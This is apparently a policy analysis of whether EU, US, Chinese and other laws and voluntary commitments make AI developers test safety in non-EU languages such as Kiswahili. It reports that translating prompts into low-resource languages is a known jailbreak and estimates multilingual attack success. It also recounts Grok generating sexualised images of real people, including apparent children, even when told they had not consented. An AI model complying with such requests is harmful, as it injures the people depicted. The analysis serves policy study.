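| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices |
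| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some products will be exempt for longer, because the requirements generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. According to one of the recitals, a single unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the German firm lawfully sells one copy in Hamburg in November 2027, it can therefore keep selling that design to private employers without meeting the data requirements.

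General chatbots mostly fall outside these requirements. The high-risk classification depends largely on what the provider intends the product for, so ChatGPT does not become a high-risk medical system when a parent asks it about a fever. A company that sold a symptom checker as a medical device could face the requirements from August 2028, but only for the European market.

### Systemic risk and the Union market

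The Act has separate rules for the model inside the chatbot. Article 3(65) defines a *systemic risk* as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

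Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level".

A wave of bad advice about malaria in Kenya would count as a systemic risk only if it had a significant impact on the Union market. The definition mentions public health and "society as a whole" without saying whose, but harm to either matters only as a cause of that impact. The risk could qualify if the bad advice helped an infectious disease spread to Europe, but children on the Kenyan coast could die of untreated malaria without any significant effect on the Union market.

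Bad advice about fevers also fits the Act's definition of systemic risk poorly, wherever the user lives. The definition covers risks "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a model gives such advice because it knows too little or applies its knowledge badly, and less capable models presumably do so more often. The parent in Lyon therefore gets little help from the systemic-risk rules either. The main protections that Lyon has and Mombasa lacks are the Digital Services Act's risk assessment and European consumer law.

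Help with a cyberattack fits the definition much better. The most advanced models are likely to give the most useful help, and an attack on European hospitals would affect the EU wherever it was launched from.

### Would a developer have to test in Kiswahili?

The Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to a recital of the 2026 amendments, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act, although companies can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

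*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers that sign it to identify a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the chapter makes a significant impact on the Union market an "essential characteristic" of all of them.

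The chapter requires evaluations in the relevant modalities, such as text, images or audio, but does not specify any natural language. So if a developer signs the Code and offers the same model in Lyon and Mombasa, the chapter does not expressly require it to test in Kiswahili. Several provisions could still require such tests indirectly, at least for some risks.

The duty to test safeguards is the provision most likely to require testing for people outside the EU. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and developers must check that they do using techniques that are at least state of the art. Translating a prompt into a low-resource language has been a known jailbreak since 2023, so a developer that tested its safeguards only in English would be ignoring a published attack and could hardly call its methods state of the art.

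A simple calculation shows why the number of languages matters. Suppose that a model wrongly helps with a dangerous request 2% of the time in any given language. If an attacker tries the request once in each of 30 languages, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses a request in Danish is likely to refuse it in Swedish too. But an attacker who knows which language has the weakest safeguards can use it. For cross-border harm, the developer should therefore care most about that language, even if almost none of its customers speak it. The parent in Mombasa can't choose a language this way and needs a good answer in Kiswahili.

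This duty is still limited. Developers have to test a safeguard only as thoroughly as their case for the model's safety depends on it. If a model could not help anyone build a weapon even without its safeguards, it hardly matters whether it refuses such requests in Kiswahili. Developers can also choose which languages to sample. A developer that tests in Zulu and Bengali and finds no weakness might reasonably conclude that it need not test every other language.

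The Code also requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it could, so evaluators should test in Kiswahili if those people might use it. But these tests are meant to find the most a model can do, and most models are probably most capable in English. This provision therefore gives less reason to test other languages than the duty on safeguards does.

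Evaluators must also match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. The Code's examples of context are technical: access to tools and "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it to carry out a task. If context also includes language, the requirement could help people in Mombasa, especially if the developer knows that a start-up in Nairobi has built a Kiswahili health chatbot on its model. Even then, it applies only to evaluations of systemic risks. The developer might have to test whether the Nairobi chatbot could help someone to grow a dangerous pathogen, but not whether it recognises the signs of malaria.

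Another route is *external validity*, which means that an evaluation's results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the evaluation. An evaluation entirely in English might be a poor guide to a model that many people use in other languages. But one way to demonstrate external validity is to document how the test differs from real use. A developer might be able to say that it tested only in English and explain why it expects similar results in other languages, without testing in them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, might find that explanation inadequate for safeguards, given the evidence that safeguards can fail in other languages.

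If a developer does test in Kiswahili, the Code's requirements for scientific rigour would help make the results reliable. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs among the ways to show that results are accurate. A test as small as the 14-prompt one in West African languages would probably not meet the requirements.

The Code also lists the number of a model's business users and end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, and does not limit the count to people in the EU. By contrast, the threshold in Annex XIII of the Act for presuming that a model has a high impact on the internal market includes only business users established in the Union. A hundred million users in India could therefore add to a developer's estimate of a risk under the Code, but they could not make the risk systemic by themselves, because a systemic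 risk must have a significant impact on the Union market.

### Incidents, regional versions and what the AI Office can see

The reporting rules may reach further than the testing rules. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes any in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, and it sets no limit on where the person must be. Under the Code, developers must report a death to the AI Office within ten days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. Read literally, this covers a child in Mombasa who dies after a chatbot tells the parent to wait. The Commission might decide that a law about harm in the Union should not require reports of deaths in Kenya, and a developer would rarely find out about such a death anyway.

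A report could in principle lead to more tests, since developers have to take serious incidents into account when they reassess a model. But the reassessment is about systemic risk, so a developer could report the death and still correctly conclude that the Code did not require it to evaluate advice about fevers in Kiswahili.

The Code may also discourage developers from giving other regions a version with weaker safeguards against systemic risks. Developers must describe to the AI Office the versions of a model that are on the market or in use, including how their safeguards differ. The Code defines "use" as use by the developer or anyone else, with no territorial limit, so the requirement arguably covers a version for Kenya that lacks a filter against help with cyberattacks. It would cover a missing filter for bad medical advice only if such advice were a systemic risk.

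An exemption could also hide weaknesses in less-tested languages. A developer can skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the developer must know of no difference that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse. A developer that has never tested either model in Yoruba could meet this last condition even if the new model is less safe in Yoruba, because it would not know of the difference.

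A Kenyan authority also could not check which languages a developer tested, because the Code gives authorities outside the EU no right to this information. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office could clarify much of this without a new law. The Code says developers should interpret it in line with the Office's guidance, and according to the European Commission, the Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. Developers also have to consider relevant information from the international network of AI safety institutes if the Office endorses the network for this. Members of that network ran the 2025 joint exercise on ten languages. The Office could therefore endorse that work and advise developers to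 include several low-resource languages whenever they test safeguards against jailbreaks.

Such guidance would clarify the duty for cyberattacks and weapons. A duty to test the malaria advice a model gives Kenyan users would require an amendment to the Act, because the definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market and guidance cannot change that definition.

### Image filters and content moderators

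One of the Act's new bans gives companies another reason to test in many languages. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not put an AI system on the EU market if it is intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

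A recital explains that providers should account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Typing a request in another language needs no modification. If an image generator refused a request in English and French but accepted it in Kiswahili, people in the EU could easily exploit this, and the provider might be in breach. It is unclear how many languages a provider has to check, because its measures need only be reasonable for the particular system.

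The ban could do more for people in Kenya than the rules on systemic risk do. It protects any identifiable person, without specifying where that person lives, and it applies without any need to show an impact on the Union market. If a provider fixes the Kiswahili filter because of the ban and runs the same filter worldwide, a teenager in Mombasa whose classmates try to make fake nude pictures of her will benefit. But the ban covers only systems on the Union market or in use there, so the provider could switch the filter off in Kenya without breaching it.

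EU lawmakers were more explicit about language in the Digital Services Act. Article 42 requires very large online platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation for their service in the EU, broken down by the official languages of the member states. Anyone can therefore check how many moderators a platform has for Maltese, for example. Platforms must also publish the moderators' linguistic expertise and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

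The AI Act contains no equivalent of the rule on platforms for general-purpose models. A developer does not have to publish how many safety prompts it ran in an EU language such as Maltese or a non-EU language such as Kiswahili. The rule on platforms may not apply to ChatGPT either, because it covers very large online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

A language table of this kind would be a modest addition to the AI Act, but it would help some people outside Europe more than others. The EU's 24 official languages include French, Spanish and Portuguese, which hundreds of millions of people speak in Africa and Latin America. A French speaker in Dakar might benefit from tests meant for users in Lyon, although the tests could still miss local meanings. Someone who writes in Wolof would probably not benefit at all. A reporting requirement is also weaker than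 a requirement to test models or hire moderators, since a platform can comply by reporting that it has no moderators for a language.

### The export ban that did not become law

During the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed a rule aimed at harm abroad. Its 2023 text would have extended the Act to companies in the EU that sold prohibited AI systems abroad. The Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and treats them worse as a result. Under that text, a German company could not have sold a social scoring system to a government outside the EU.

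Amnesty International saw a gap in this proposal before the full Parliament voted on it. The draft could limit exports of prohibited AI, but a company could still avoid the law by developing a high-risk system solely for export. High-risk systems are legal in the EU if they meet the Act's requirements. Parliament's proposal would have stopped the sale of some products without requiring anyone to test the rest, so it would not have helped applicants in Kenya whom the German hiring tool ranked unfairly.

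Amnesty International was mainly concerned about surveillance. Its *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* reported that China had used systems from companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands in mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used cameras from a Dutch company. These examples do not show that each product would have met the Act's definition of a prohibited system.

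Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators then had to reconcile it with the Commission's original proposal and the position member states had agreed in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three texts side by side that September. The political deal that negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 did not include the export ban.

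Amnesty International called the result a "dangerous double standard" in *EU*, its statement on the deal, because European companies could profit abroad from technology that lawmakers considered too harmful for people at home. Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024, and the member states did so in May. Article 2 of the final text contains no rule on exports.

Lawmakers left a proposed ban on exporting the most harmful systems out of the Act. That makes it harder to argue that they meant the ordinary data requirements to protect job applicants in Nairobi when the same hiring tool is sold there and in Hamburg. The argument is not conclusive, since negotiators drop proposals for many reasons and a ban on sales is more drastic than a rule about data.

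Lawmakers had another chance to address exports when they amended the Act in 2026. *AI Omnibus analysis* (June 2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, listed the continued export of prohibited AI systems among the issues that still needed attention. The final amendments banned systems that generate intimate images without consent, but did not ban exporting them. A developer in Berlin who sold such an app only to customers in Kenya would not be placing it on the Union market, although other laws, including German criminal law, might still apply.

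## What do other countries' laws require, and can smaller markets enforce their own?

Most laws outside the EU protect the parent in Mombasa no better than the AI Act does. Under California's law on advanced models, a death in Kenya counts the same as one in California, but only in a catastrophe such as a biological attack. China's rules for generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Some countries that import AI models now have their own AI laws, and several made a foreign company change its product in early 2026 over a harm that anyone could see. None of these laws appears to require a safety test in any particular language.

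### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

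The definition has no geographic limit, so all 50 people could be in Mombasa. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. California can write its law this way because it regulates the companies that train the models, and many of those companies have their headquarters in the state. California courts usually presume that a state law does not apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature says so, but this matters little when the company assesses its models in San Francisco.

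Bad advice about a child's fever would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many children died, so the law helps parents in California no more than parents in Kenya. Each death would follow from a separate conversation, so the deaths would be hard to call a single incident, as the definition requires, and giving wrong medical advice is not one of the model behaviors it lists.

The attack on the hospital in Lyon might not count either, because a criminal who gets a model to write malicious software and then uses it himself is directing the attack. SB 53 would more plausibly cover an AI agent that broke into the hospital on its own after a short instruction, but the harm would still have to pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The law covers fewer cross-border harms than its lack of a territorial limit suggests.

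SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report, before or when it releases a new frontier model, that lists the languages the model supports. The law does not define "supports" or require tests in those languages. A developer could list Kiswahili without running a single safety prompt in it, or leave it out even though the model answers in it fluently. The list would at least give a Kenyan official a reason to ask which of the listed languages the developer had tested.

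A company's own framework could do more, because large developers must comply with the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI wrote that it would test its safeguards against weapons requests in every supported language, California could fine it for not testing in Kiswahili. The risk of a fine also gives a company's lawyers a reason to leave out such a commitment. The penalty for a single violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, although repeated violations could add up.

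Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the parent in Mombasa cannot. But any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not require them to live in California. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

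One possible exception is the rule that a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the danger were in Mombasa, that authority could be the Kenyan police, though the duty depends partly on what other laws require.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have made developers detail their testing procedures in a safety protocol. The amended version replaces the protocol with a framework like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical transparency reports. New York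 therefore also requires a list of supported languages. *What the RAISE Act Does*, from the news site AlgeriaTech, quotes the law as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, a condition based on the model's location rather than the victims'.

Federal law could override both. The White House's (2026) national policy framework would pre-empt state AI laws, but it was still only a proposal in July. Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation in late September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

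### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the two-page accord sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

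In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

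None of the detailed press accounts of the accord mentions users outside the United States or testing in other languages. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, quotes the signatories as wanting to build trust with "customers and the public", without specifying which country's public. Some of the accord would still benefit people abroad. For example, companies are supposed to make sure their models do not break into computer systems unexpectedly, which would protect a hospital's network in Mombasa as well as one in Boston.

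An auditor who took the accord's weapons risks seriously would also have good reason to test jailbreaks in several languages. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the published summaries leave the details of the audits open. There is no sign that anyone will ask the auditors to look at medical advice, even in English.

### China's rules stop at the mainland

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover a Chinese company that develops a model but does not offer it to that public, such as a company in Hangzhou that offers a chatbot only to people in Kenya, or even in Hong Kong.

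Within mainland China, the rules are stricter than American ones in some ways. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. All providers must prevent content that the government prohibits, take steps against discrimination, and improve the accuracy of what their services generate. The accuracy duty is relevant to a wrong answer about a child's fever, which SB 53 does not cover, but it applies only within the mainland and would not help a parent in Mombasa.

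*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out basic safety requirements for these services and took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, Chinese standards of this kind require rigorous sampling of training data and outputs. The standards mainly reflect leaders' worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and it is unclear how closely companies will follow them. The Measures do not mention any specific language, including Tibetan and Uyghur, which millions of people in China speak.

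Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final version of China's rules added a power to use "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese law. In practice this means blocking them. China's regulator can do this easily because the state already filters the internet and domestic companies offer good substitutes, a combination few other importing countries have.

| Measure | Whose harm counts | What a company must do about testing | Language |
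|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone's, but only in a catastrophe | Publish and follow its own framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Must list supported languages |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Must list supported languages |
| White House accord | Not specified in press accounts | Monitor models and hire an auditor, voluntarily | None mentioned in press accounts |
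| China's 2023 Measures | Mainly that of people and the state in mainland China | Carry out a security assessment, if the service could influence public opinion | None named |

The American government has been open about leaving other countries to look after themselves. Its delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 promoted exports of American AI and spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). For a country such as Kenya, that sovereignty would mean writing its own rules and getting companies in California to follow them.

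### What importing countries ask of foreign companies

South Korea has gone furthest among the importing countries considered here. Its AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign companies without an office in the country, such as those with at least a million daily users there, must also appoint a local agent whom the ministry can contact and send legal notices to.

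Korea's Act requires developers to assess risks but does not appear to require them to do so in Korean. Even if it did, a company that earns billions of dollars would not test its model in Korean to avoid the maximum fine, which is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. Korea's influence depends much more on how much companies want its customers, many of whom pay for AI products, and on its capable safety institute.

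Vietnam's parliament passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam, and for some systems a commercial presence or an authorised representative. As in the EU, a provider's duties depend largely on whether the law treats its product as high-risk, which is easier to establish for a hospital's diagnostic tool than for a general chatbot. The government wants more AI in Vietnamese, but supporting the development of Vietnamese models does not make OpenAI test its safeguards in the language.

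India has far more ChatGPT users than either country and much less AI-specific law. In March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Since then, India has mostly relied on its existing rules for online platforms, which it tightened in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic images and much faster removal of illegal content. These duties apply after a model has produced something and do little about wrong advice in a private conversation.

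Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would require risk assessments and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per infringement, several hundred times the Korean maximum.

Kenya and Nigeria have relied mainly on laws that predate ChatGPT. Kenya's *Data Protection Act*, from 2019, covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. It could help the parent in Mombasa find out what OpenAI had stored about the child, but not whether the answer about the fever was sound. Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, sets out goals but does not bind companies.

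### The Grok images

Governments got a chance to test their powers at the turn of 2026. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

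Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within the week. India gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about the images. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission began formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

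xAI changed the product in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images without making any of them safer. On 14 January X announced two further measures. One stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and X said this applied to all users. The other stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal.

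So X made one change everywhere and the other only where the law required it, which is a clear case of divisibility. Women in countries without a suitable law got only the first protection. The law also had to be in place already, because a parliament cannot pass one in the two weeks a scandal lasts.

The worldwide change covered Grok's account on X, but journalists found that the separate Grok app and website could still be used to undress people in images. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in late January got sexualised images of real people from most of their prompts, even when they told it that the people had not consented.

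It is hard to know how much the blocks contributed. X announced its main changes three or four days after Indonesia and Malaysia acted, but Britain, India and the EU were threatening action in the same week and California opened its investigation on the day of the announcement. Any of these might have mattered more to an American company than losing its Malaysian users for a fortnight. The blocks probably mattered more afterwards, because a government that has blocked a service can ask for commitments before restoring it. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January after X promised safeguards, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

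Indonesia's block took less than two weeks but left no general rule that would apply to other companies. The EU took longer to adopt a lasting rule. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, links the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" to the Grok scandal. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It covers both providers and people who use the tools to make such images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*. Companies had until 2 December to comply, about eleven months after the first wave of images.

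Grok was an unusually easy case for a small regulator. The images were public, almost everyone agreed that they were wrong, and an official in Jakarta could check whether a fix worked by typing a request. The failure in Mombasa has none of these features. It happens in a private conversation, the parent may never learn that the answer was bad, and an official would need several hundred test prompts and a doctor to measure how often it happens. Governments' success against Grok is therefore weak evidence that they could make companies improve medical advice.

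### Could a Kenyan court hold a foreign developer liable?

In Kenya, the best evidence on whether smaller markets can enforce their own laws comes from cases about Facebook. In 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi. Meareg's father was murdered during the war in Tigray after Facebook posts attacked him. The three argue that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts and that Meta employed too few moderators who understood Ethiopian languages. They want better moderation and a compensation fund of more than $1 billion.

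Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over an American company, but in April 2025 the High Court disagreed and allowed the case to proceed. The Court of Appeal had reached a similar conclusion in September 2024 in two other cases, which content moderators in Nairobi had brought against Meta over their working conditions and dismissals.

After these rulings, a company can no longer assume that having its headquarters in California keeps it out of a Kenyan court. But the rulings decided only where the cases could be heard, not whether Meta was liable. Meta's connection to Kenya was also unusually strong, because a contractor moderated Facebook posts for much of Africa from an office in Nairobi. OpenAI could argue that it has users in Kenya but no such operation.

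A parent whose child died of malaria would also have to show that the chatbot's answer caused the delay in seeking treatment, and that a reasonable developer would have done better. Evidence that the developer had tested the chatbot's answers about fevers in English and never in Kiswahili would help her, but the company holds that evidence and a court would have to order its disclosure. She would avoid one difficulty in the Facebook case, because the company's own model, not another user, wrote the answer.

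If a Kenyan parent won damages in a Kenyan court, she might have to collect the money in the United States. California's law on foreign judgments generally lets its courts enforce awards of damages if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. The law does not cover fines, penalties, or orders to do something, such as test the model in Kiswahili. She could therefore be in a better position in a California court than a Kenyan regulator with an unpaid fine.

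### What gives a small market leverage

A company has a financial reason to meet a country's demand if

*pV* + *F* > *C*,

where *V* is the profit it expects from that country, *p* is the probability that refusing will cost it the market, *F* is the fine it expects to pay and *C* is the cost of complying. Suppose that a developer makes $2 million a year in Kenya, sees a 5% chance of a year-long block and expects no fine. Refusing costs it $100,000 on average. If testing and fixing the model in Kiswahili would cost $300,000, it will probably refuse. These numbers are invented, and reputation or conscience might persuade the company anyway, but they show why a small country has trouble even when its demand is cheap to meet.

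Blocking a service raises *p*, and it can work when the market is big enough. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which had more than 20 million users there, on 30 August 2024 after the company refused to obey its orders and name a legal representative. X complied, paid about 28.6 million reais in fines and came back on 8 October. A company in San Francisco might not notice a block by Malawi. The threat would also be less credible, because a block would take the service away from Malawians who get mostly good answers from it, some of whom have no other source of medical advice.

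Companies can respond to enforcement by threatening to leave. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users and their data. Meta told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and the services stayed. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so few other African governments could be as confident that a company would not leave. They may also worry about US retaliation, since Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

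Governments can avoid much of this confrontation when they are the buyer. A health ministry buying a chatbot for its clinics can ask every bidder for test results in Kiswahili, on questions written by Kenyan doctors, and reject bidders that have none. This requires no new AI law and no power over foreign companies. The White House's wish to export American AI may help, because a government can make safety tests part of the deal. However, a contract for clinics does not help a parent who uses the free version of ChatGPT at home unless the developer makes the same improvements to that version.

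Joint action is probably the most promising option for countries that share a language. Kiswahili is widely spoken in Kenya and Tanzania and is also used in Uganda, Rwanda and the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, all of which belong to the East African Community. If these countries agreed on one test and threatened to act together, *V* would rise and *C* would stay almost the same. In the invented example, a combined market worth $8 million would raise the expected cost of refusing to $400,000, enough to justify the $300,000. The countries that blocked Grok did so within days of one another, but they acted separately and each negotiated Grok's return on its own. Joint action would help Giriama speakers much less, since almost all of them live in Kenya.

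### Open-weight models leave nobody to call

All of these methods depend on a company that provides the service and could lose something by refusing to comply. A clinic in Mombasa that runs an open-weight model on its own computer may have downloaded the file once, for free. If the Kenyan government blocks the download page, the clinic still has its copy. The developer earns nothing in Kenya, so *V* is close to zero, and it may have no office, agent or assets there for a court to reach.

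Many of the most widely used open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's share of use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, partly because it is free. China's Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so they do not cover a clinic in Kenya that uses one of these models. SB 53, an American state law, is unlikely to fill the gap because it applies only to models above a certain size. It does cover open-weight models, since it treats making a model available for copying as deployment, and its definition of a developer is not limited to American companies.

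DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger and some may cross the threshold, but a model small enough to run on a clinic's computer is unlikely to reach it.

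Kenya could still regulate the people who use the file. If a start-up in Nairobi builds a health chatbot on a Chinese model, it has an address, a bank account and local customers, and the government could require it to test the chatbot in Kiswahili before selling it. The duty would then fall on a company that may have five employees and no experience of safety testing, while the developer, which knows most about the model, would have no duty. A strict rule might lead the start-up to close or the clinic to use the model without telling anyone. If the parent in Mombasa runs a small model on her own phone, there is no Kenyan business between her and the developer to regulate.

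## Do companies' voluntary commitments cover more languages and regions?

In February 2026, most of the leading American AI companies promised in New Delhi to strengthen the evaluation of AI across languages and cultures. As written, this voluntary commitment goes further than the laws of the EU, California or China, but it has no deadline, list of languages or penalty, and it is mostly about how well models work. The companies' firmer commitments concern catastrophes. They give a developer reason to check whether its model refuses a weapons request in Kiswahili, but not to check its advice to the parent in Mombasa about a fever.

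### The New Delhi promise

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. Under the first, companies will publish anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity.

The second commitment is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*, Vaishnaw said it aims to ensure that AI "works effectively across languages, cultures and real-world use cases", particularly in the global south. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) seems to include a third and a fourth commitment, but these only repeat parts of the second.

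Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the ministry's more detailed wording, under which companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts". A *multilingual* evaluation asks a model questions in several languages, and a *contextual* one also fits the questions to the place where people will use the model. In the fever case, clinicians on the Kenyan coast could write the questions, which would make it much harder to leave out malaria.

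This wording commits companies to help build test materials, but it does not clearly commit them to run the tests on each new model or to fix the problems they find. Bhatia and colleagues read the commitments more generously, as a nonbinding requirement to conduct multilingual evaluations. Both readings are reasonable, and no one is responsible for deciding between them.

The ministry's wording also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check compliance. It sets no minimum number of languages, does not require companies to publish their scores, and includes no penalty. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that companies keep flexibility over tools and methods. *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, says companies should publish the usage data by the next AI summit, which Switzerland will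 host in Geneva in 2027, but gives no date for the language evaluations.

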